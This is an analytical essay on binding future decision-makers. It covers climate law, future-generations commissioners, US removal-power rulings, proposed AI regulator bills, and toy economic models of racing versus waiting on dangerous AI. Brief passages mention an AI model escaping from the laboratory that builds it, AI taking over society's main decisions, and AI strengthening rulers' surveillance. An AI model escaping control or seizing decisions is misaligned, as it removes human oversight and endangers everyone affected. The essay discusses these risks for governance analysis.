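The same Act covers preparation for floods, heatwaves and other effects of climate change, with much worse results. Ministers must publish an assessment of the risks and a programme of measures every five years, but the Act sets no equivalent of a carbon budget for this work. In 2025 the committee rated delivery as good for none of the outcomes it examined. The same committee reported to the same ministers on both emissions and preparation, so the lack of a numerical limit may explain part of the difference. Emissions were also easier to cut, because closing a few dozen coal plants achieves more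 than strengthening thousands of drains.

Parliament can repeal the Act by a simple majority. This hardly mattered while both main parties supported the Act, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Reform UK, which led most national polls at the time, also wants to abandon net zero. Ministers had until the end of June 2026 to set the carbon budget for 2038–42. A government elected by 2029 could cancel that budget before the period begins.

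### Commissioners for future generations

Some countries have appointed an official to speak for people who can't vote yet. A Welsh law of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a Future Generations Commissioner with a seven-year term to advise them. Bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but may reject them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost as well as its environmental damage, so it isn't clear how much her opposition mattered.

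Israel's commissioner had more power over legislation. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the post in 2001 and gave it to Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could demand information from ministries and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Some members thought the office cost too much and interfered with their work. Nobody replaced Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission in 2010. Hungary created a similar ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's role in 2012.

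With so few cases, nobody can show that the Israeli office failed because of its power, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone designing a strong watchdog. Ministers have little reason to spend political effort abolishing the Welsh commissioner, who can only advise. Every politician with an urgent bill has a reason to get rid of an office that can delay legislation, and the future people who benefit from the office cannot defend it.

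### Who can dismiss an American regulator

For almost a century, Congress tried to insulate American regulators by limiting the president's power to fire the people who ran them. In 1935, the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could require a reason for dismissal, such as neglect of duty. The court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the case began when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress cannot stop the president from firing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power at will.

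According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies. Gargano's *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove* (2026) reports that these agencies include two that oversee banks and credit unions.

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had written to Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, saying that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements and declaring her removed, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the court ruled that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows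 Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls this a narrow ruling. A president who gave a governor a proper hearing might still be able to remove her.

The court based the exception on history. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* quotes an earlier order in which the majority called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first national banks. Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices did not decide how much executive power the Fed can use while its governors have this protection. Setting interest rates fits the historical tradition better than punishing a bank for breaking rules.

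The Fed has other protections. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years. A president who waits for terms to expire therefore needs about eight years to appoint a majority. Resignations speed this up, and the president also chooses the chair. The Fed pays its costs from its own income, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget.

Independent funding does little to protect an agency if the president can dismiss its head at will. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis, draw its money from the Fed. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In 2025 Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next quarterly payment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

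An American AI regulator that could license models, fine developers or stop a release would exercise executive power, so *Slaughter* would almost certainly apply to it. It also has no two-hundred-year-old predecessor to justify an exception like the Fed's. But according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results from dismissal, but the court has not decided such a case.

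### AI testers and the regulators proposed in 2026

Existing AI bodies have little protection. British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside a government department, without an act of Parliament. Ministers can replace its leaders or change its task, and in 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department testing body known as CAISI, is no better protected.

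Three bills before the US Congress would go further. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Body | Who can dismiss its head? | Who funds it? | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and senior officials | Its government department | No |
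| CAISI, at present | Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the department's budget | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | The bill authorises no money and only limited fees | The Secretary can, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | President, directly or through the Commerce Secretary | Presumably Congress, through the department's budget | Yes, because a model needs approval before release |
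| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | President, directly or through the Commerce Secretary | Presumably Congress, through the department's budget | The Secretary can, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

None of these bodies is insulated the way the Fed is. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so a president who wanted a model released could dismiss a Secretary who blocked it.

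The July version of the FRONTIER Act depends heavily on a new Under Secretary for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans and on licensing outside verifiers. Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need the Senate's approval.

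An earlier draft would have given the work to CAISI, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. The LessWrong essay adds that this draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill includes neither. If a law imposes strong duties but provides no money, a president can neglect it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

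Emergency orders under the July bill also expire quickly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that expires after 45 days and a final order that expires after 90, which the Secretary can renew only by making a fresh finding of danger. If each renewal had a 90% chance of surviving lobbying and changes of personnel, an order would have about a 43% chance of surviving the eight renewals needed to last a little over two years.

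These orders require a "present or impending" risk, which suits a leader with a short horizon. A Secretary who expected a line of research to become dangerous in five years could not use them to stop it now. The bill makes these orders the only way a federal official can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service carried his announcement), would reverse the effect of inaction. If the Secretary does nothing, a dangerous model goes ahead under an emergency power but waits under a licensing law. Licensing would give developers a reason to lobby for a well-staffed regulator, because a slow one would delay their products, though they might find it cheaper to lobby for a lenient one.

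Staff matter whichever system Congress chooses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release check is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

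The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test their models. It is the only one of the three proposals with a current Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues regard it as the strongest, partly because CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model. Such limits could help with time inconsistency, since a limit on training applies before a company has spent most of the money. If a government waits until a company has spent $10 billion on a model before deciding whether it is too dangerous, it will face the same pressure to give in as it does when houses already stand on a flood plain, and a company that expects this will build the model.

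Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most duties would begin in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. He would have little reason to fear its drawbacks during his term, which might make him more willing to sign it. The next president would inherit untested rules and could appoint officials who disliked them.

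None of this is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Enforcement that does not depend on the president

Congress can no longer protect the head of an AI regulator from being dismissed by the president, but it could spread enforcement among people the president cannot dismiss. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general seek fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of its reporting and verification rules. If the federal government and three states each had an independent 50% chance of acting on a breach, at least one would act about 94% of the time. The true figure would be lower because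 states would often copy one another.

The July version would also have barred states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version and the other two bills leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims could sue even if the Commerce Department had lost interest. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they could not compensate anyone if a catastrophe killed everyone.

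Private verifiers raise the problem of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The government would check verifiers' independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on it every year. But a verifier whose income depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them. Rating agencies had a similar reason to give generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

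Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

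### Democratic control and mistaken rules

The main argument against insulation is that voters can't remove the people making the decisions. Interest rates affect jobs and mortgages, and a decision to block an AI model could delay a medicine or leave a country behind a military rival. An official whom nobody can dismiss may pursue the wrong long-term goals. Members of the Knesset had a reasonable complaint when an unelected commissioner could delay their bills, even if some were thinking only of the next election.

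In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that people who worry about the far future underrate ordinary markets and democracy, which have a good record of correcting errors. Their example is Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis, but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They oppose radical new institutions for the far future, but they count the separation of powers as part of democracy, so their argument need not rule out an independent regulator. Their argument is less reassuring about a disaster that leaves nobody to correct the error.

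A partial answer from central banking is to let politicians set the goal and delegate only the means. The British government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it. Congress could similarly decide how much risk the public should bear and leave a regulator to judge whether a model exceeds that level.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an acceptable level of protection as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether a faster search for new drugs justifies a small chance of mass death, for example, is a political question, but the July bill would have private verifiers, paid by the developers, help answer it.

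Binding rules can also go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, said in a statement on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that could become outdated because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using an eighth of the computing, and the new model would be well below the threshold.

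A simple example shows when binding later leaders is worthwhile. Suppose a safety rule is worth 100 points if it is sound, but there is a 20% chance that new evidence will show it to be mistaken. Suppose also that leaders who are free to drop the rule always do so when it is mistaken, but because of their short horizons also drop it half the time when it is sound. The flexible rule is then worth 40 points on average. A rule that nobody can change is worth 80 points minus 20% of the harm it would do if mistaken, so binding is better unless that harm exceeds 200 points. If the chance of a mistake is 50%, as it might be in a field that changes as fast as AI, the threshold falls to 50 points.

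Britain's Climate Change Act falls between these extremes. Ministers can change a carbon budget if the facts behind it have changed significantly, but they have to get the committee's advice first and explain their decision to Parliament. Congress could let an AI regulator move the computing threshold in either direction on similar terms. A leader could still weaken the rule for short-term reasons, but would have to give public reasons that outside experts could check.

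## Whether a long or a short horizon favours waiting on dangerous AI

Independent agencies and carbon budgets are useful remedies for short-sightedness only if looking further ahead leads to better decisions. It may not with dangerous AI, because a patient leader cares more about both a catastrophe in ten years and the wealth, health or power that AI could bring by then.

### A model of racing and waiting

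The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. A leader gains 1 unit at the start of each year in office. If the country races to develop dangerous AI, the gain rises at once to 1.2 units a year, but there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe after ten years ends all later payoffs. If the country waits for safety research, the extra 0.2 units start three years later and the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%.

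Write s for the leader's chance of staying in office each year, which is one minus the exit hazard. Racing brings an extra 0.2 units in each of the first three years, provided that the leader is still there to collect them:

gain from racing = 0.2 × (1 + s + s²)

Racing also adds eight percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The leader has a chance of s¹⁰ of lasting until then, and would expect another 1 / (1 − s) years in office after that, at 1.2 units each:

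loss from racing = 0.08 × s¹⁰ × 1.2 / (1 − s)

A leader with a 95% yearly chance of staying in office has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and one who does can expect 20 more, worth 24 units. This leader's expected loss from racing is therefore 0.08 × 0.60 × 24, or about 1.15 units, twice the gain. A leader with an 80% yearly chance will probably be gone before the danger comes.

| Leader | Gain from racing | Loss from racing | Choice | Loss with a personal stake of 10 | Choice |
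|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of staying each year | 0.57 | 1.15 | Waits | 1.95 | Waits |
| 80% chance of staying each year | 0.49 | 0.05 | Races | 0.85 | Waits |
| Leaves in two years | 0.40 | 0 | Races | 0.80 | Waits |

The last two columns add an assumed personal loss of 10 units from a catastrophe, which the leader suffers whether or not they are still in office and does not discount for delay. All three leaders then wait. A personal loss of about 5.5 units would be enough, so even an insecure leader would wait if they valued their life and family more than five or six years in office.

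A leader with no personal stake waits only if the chance of staying in office is above about 92% a year. The autocoup leaders who lasted 10.8 years on average had a chance of about 91%, so a typical one would race. Impatience makes waiting rarer. If the leader with a 95% chance of staying also discounts the future by 5% a year, next year's payoff has a weight of 0.90, which is below the 0.92 needed to wait, so this leader races too.

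### Earlier dangers, disbelief and rivals

If the catastrophe came after three years instead of ten, the 80% leader's loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.25 units, still less than the gain. For this leader, the size of the risk matters more than its timing. If racing carried something like Christiano's coin-flip odds of catastrophe after three years, and waiting removed the danger, the loss would be about 1.5 units and this leader would wait. The leader with two years left would still race in that case, but would wait if the coin flip came after one year. Racing would then give that leader an expected 1.8 units, compared with 2 from waiting.

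A leader with a long horizon may still race if they doubt the danger or doubt that waiting would reduce it. The 95% leader waits only if waiting seems to lower the risk by at least four percentage points. A leader who puts the danger of racing at 3% will race, even if waiting would remove that danger entirely. A leader who thinks the danger is 10% whatever anyone does will also race.

Growiec and Prettner argued in *The Paradox of Doom* that believing in a risk of extinction can also make people less patient. Suppose the 95% leader comes to believe that humanity faces a 4% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The weight on next year falls from 0.95 to about 0.91. Racing then gains 0.55 units and loses only 0.43, so the leader races. The extra impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who knew the exact date would discount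 the years before it no more steeply than if they ignored extinction. The model uses a constant yearly risk and leaves out every other reason for impatience, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how strong it is in real leaders.

The model so far has only one country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states that each choose between racing and pausing. When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, self-interest alone can make a state pause. But in one situation it describes, both states would rather pause together than race together, yet each fears that the other will race while it pauses. In the simple model, if a rival races anyway, waiting might lower the risk only from 10% to 8%. By waiting, the 95% leader would then save about 0.29 units and give up 0.57, so even a patient leader would race.

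### AI that keeps a ruler in power

AI could also change how long a ruler stays in power. Surveillance systems might find plotters sooner, and autonomous weapons might reduce a ruler's need for soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI raised a ruler's chance of staying in office each year from 95% to 98%, his expected time in office would rise from 20 years to 50. At 1 unit a year, this would add 30 units to the value of his office, far more than the extra 0.2 units a year could add.

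| Effect of AI on the ruler's security | Expected value of racing | Expected value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: he stays at 95% | 22.6 | 23.1 | Waits |
| Raises it to 98%, but only if he races | 55.1 | 23.1 | Races |
| Raises it to 98% whenever AI arrives | 55.1 | 53.4 | Races |
| None: he is already at 98% | 55.1 | 58.4 | Waits |

In the third row, waiting only postpones the extra security, but the ruler still races. During the three-year delay he has a 14% chance of losing office, compared with 6% if AI is already protecting him. He would wait only if his personal stake were more than 21 units, compared with about 400 in the second row.

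A long horizon strengthens this motive. For an insecure leader, the same rise of three percentage points, from 80% to 83%, would add less than one unit to the value of office. A ruler who expected AI to make him easier to remove would have the opposite motive, as Francis I had with railways.

The last row suggests that once a ruler is secure at 98%, he has a strong reason to be careful with the next generation of AI, because he has decades of power to lose. He might therefore race to build the systems that protect him and then restrict anything more dangerous. This would be safe only if the first systems stayed under human control. There seems to be no good estimate of how far AI would lengthen a ruler's tenure, so the 98% is a guess, but the motive is strong even if the true effect is smaller.

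### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

Economists have asked a related question about society as a whole, which is how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for what AI might give them. In the first model that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

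yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or about six years of consumption at about $40,000 a year. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is six times that risk, or 6%, so people should use the AI. With a yearly risk of 2%, the left side is 12%, and they should never start using it.

In Jones's model, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption as people grow richer, so they should eventually stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly additional wealth loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With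 a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Patience makes no difference, because Jones assumes for simplicity that all the growth and risk arrive immediately.

In his second model, growth comes gradually, but the risk of extinction comes once, when people adopt the AI. If their risk aversion is 2, they should accept up to a 4.9% risk to raise growth from 2% to 10%. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk, because extra wealth soon adds little value. But if the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept a 29% risk for the 10% growth and longer lives, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra wealth does.

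Patience can raise or lower the risk a society should accept from AI. When Jones lowered the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the version of the model with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a patient society gives more weight to the future it could lose. When AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. A patient leader should therefore be more cautious than an impatient one if they expect AI to bring mainly wealth, but could accept more risk if they expect it to bring much longer lives.

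Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who also value the survival of humanity would accept less risk. He also leaves out safety research, and notes that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

### Decisions by a few people who tolerate risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that AI takes over society's main decisions, after which growth could speed up enormously or humanity could die out. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. The table gives some of their answers for an AI that raises growth to 30% a year.

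| Discount rate | Immediate extinction risk accepted (risk aversion 1) | Immediate extinction risk accepted (risk aversion 1.5) | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction (risk aversion 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | after 118 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | after 196 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | after 613 years |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | after 3,567 years |

A more patient planner always accepts less risk of extinction that comes later. Growiec and Prettner write that such a planner accepts more risk when it is immediate, because survivors enjoy the growth for so long. Their figures support this only when risk aversion is low. At a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the accepted risk hardly changes as the discount rate drops from 5% to 3%, and it falls if the discount rate is lowered further.

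Risk aversion affects how much risk is accepted far more than patience does. At a discount rate of 3%, lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 raises the accepted risk about 160-fold. Growiec and Prettner think this is a practical problem, because a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide for everyone, and their careers suggest that they tolerate unusual amounts of risk. For example, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25%, yet their companies keep developing more capable models.

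That behaviour is weak evidence about temperament, since a cautious executive might also continue if stopping would only let a rival build the same thing. By Jones's reasoning, rich people should also be more careful than others, because they gain little from extra consumption. But a leader may be racing for power or a place in history, and the value of gaining more of these may not fall as quickly. If Growiec and Prettner are right about who will decide, choosing more cautious people would improve safety much more than giving the same people longer terms.

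### Why a patient society might adopt AI slowly

Waiting also gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it by then could not switch back, and the damage in each would be between one and five times that sector's output.

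Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the least can go wrong, and speed up later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises output growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

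In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. Their formula implies that a more patient society should adopt the technology even more slowly.

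Few leaders will stay in office long enough to complete such a plan. A leader with a 5% chance of leaving office each year has only about a 13% chance of lasting 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt new technology too early when they bear only part of the damage, and a leader with a small stake in the country has the same motive.

The results depend on two assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. If using AI in a few safe sectors is the only way to learn how it fails, society should start using it sooner. The second is that the danger comes from adoption. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks for 40 years would not help if a model escaped from the laboratory developing it.

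### What delay costs people alive now

The strongest selfish argument against a long wait is that everyone alive today will otherwise die anyway. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it at once would then lengthen the average remaining life as long as

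(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That comparison allows only two choices, building superintelligence now or never. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, some delay is often best, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when research makes slow but steady progress, because very fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable and waiting achieves little if progress is very slow. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system, so in many cases he would develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it. He would also base the length of the pause on safety tests, though he warns that tests help only if decision-makers act on the results.

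Discounting has no fixed effect in these models either. An impatient person prefers to wait if AI only lengthens life, because the extra centuries are too far away to count for much, but wants AI sooner if it also makes life far better.

Bostrom's argument suggests that a personal stake may not make leaders careful. Older people have more reason to hurry, and the presidents of China and the United States are over 70. A ruler with a 4% yearly chance of dying has about an 11.5% chance of dying during a three-year delay, while in the racing model waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by only eight percentage points. If he believes that AI would stop him ageing as soon as it arrived, he improves his own chance of survival by racing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity.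 It adds that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk, presumably because such people might use AI sooner if it were safer.

The 97% figure assumes that successful AI would cure ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 33%. The figure also assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40, although Bostrom accepts that few people would risk immediate death on a coin flip to double their remaining life. Bostrom deliberately left out everyone not yet born, and his earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the argument a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

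Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could make things worse. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes with less public oversight, which might make it easier for a small group to seize power. Enforcing a pause could also require a powerful system of control over computers and research. A ruler who ran that system might become harder to remove, and would then have a reason to keep the pause even if the AI were harmless.
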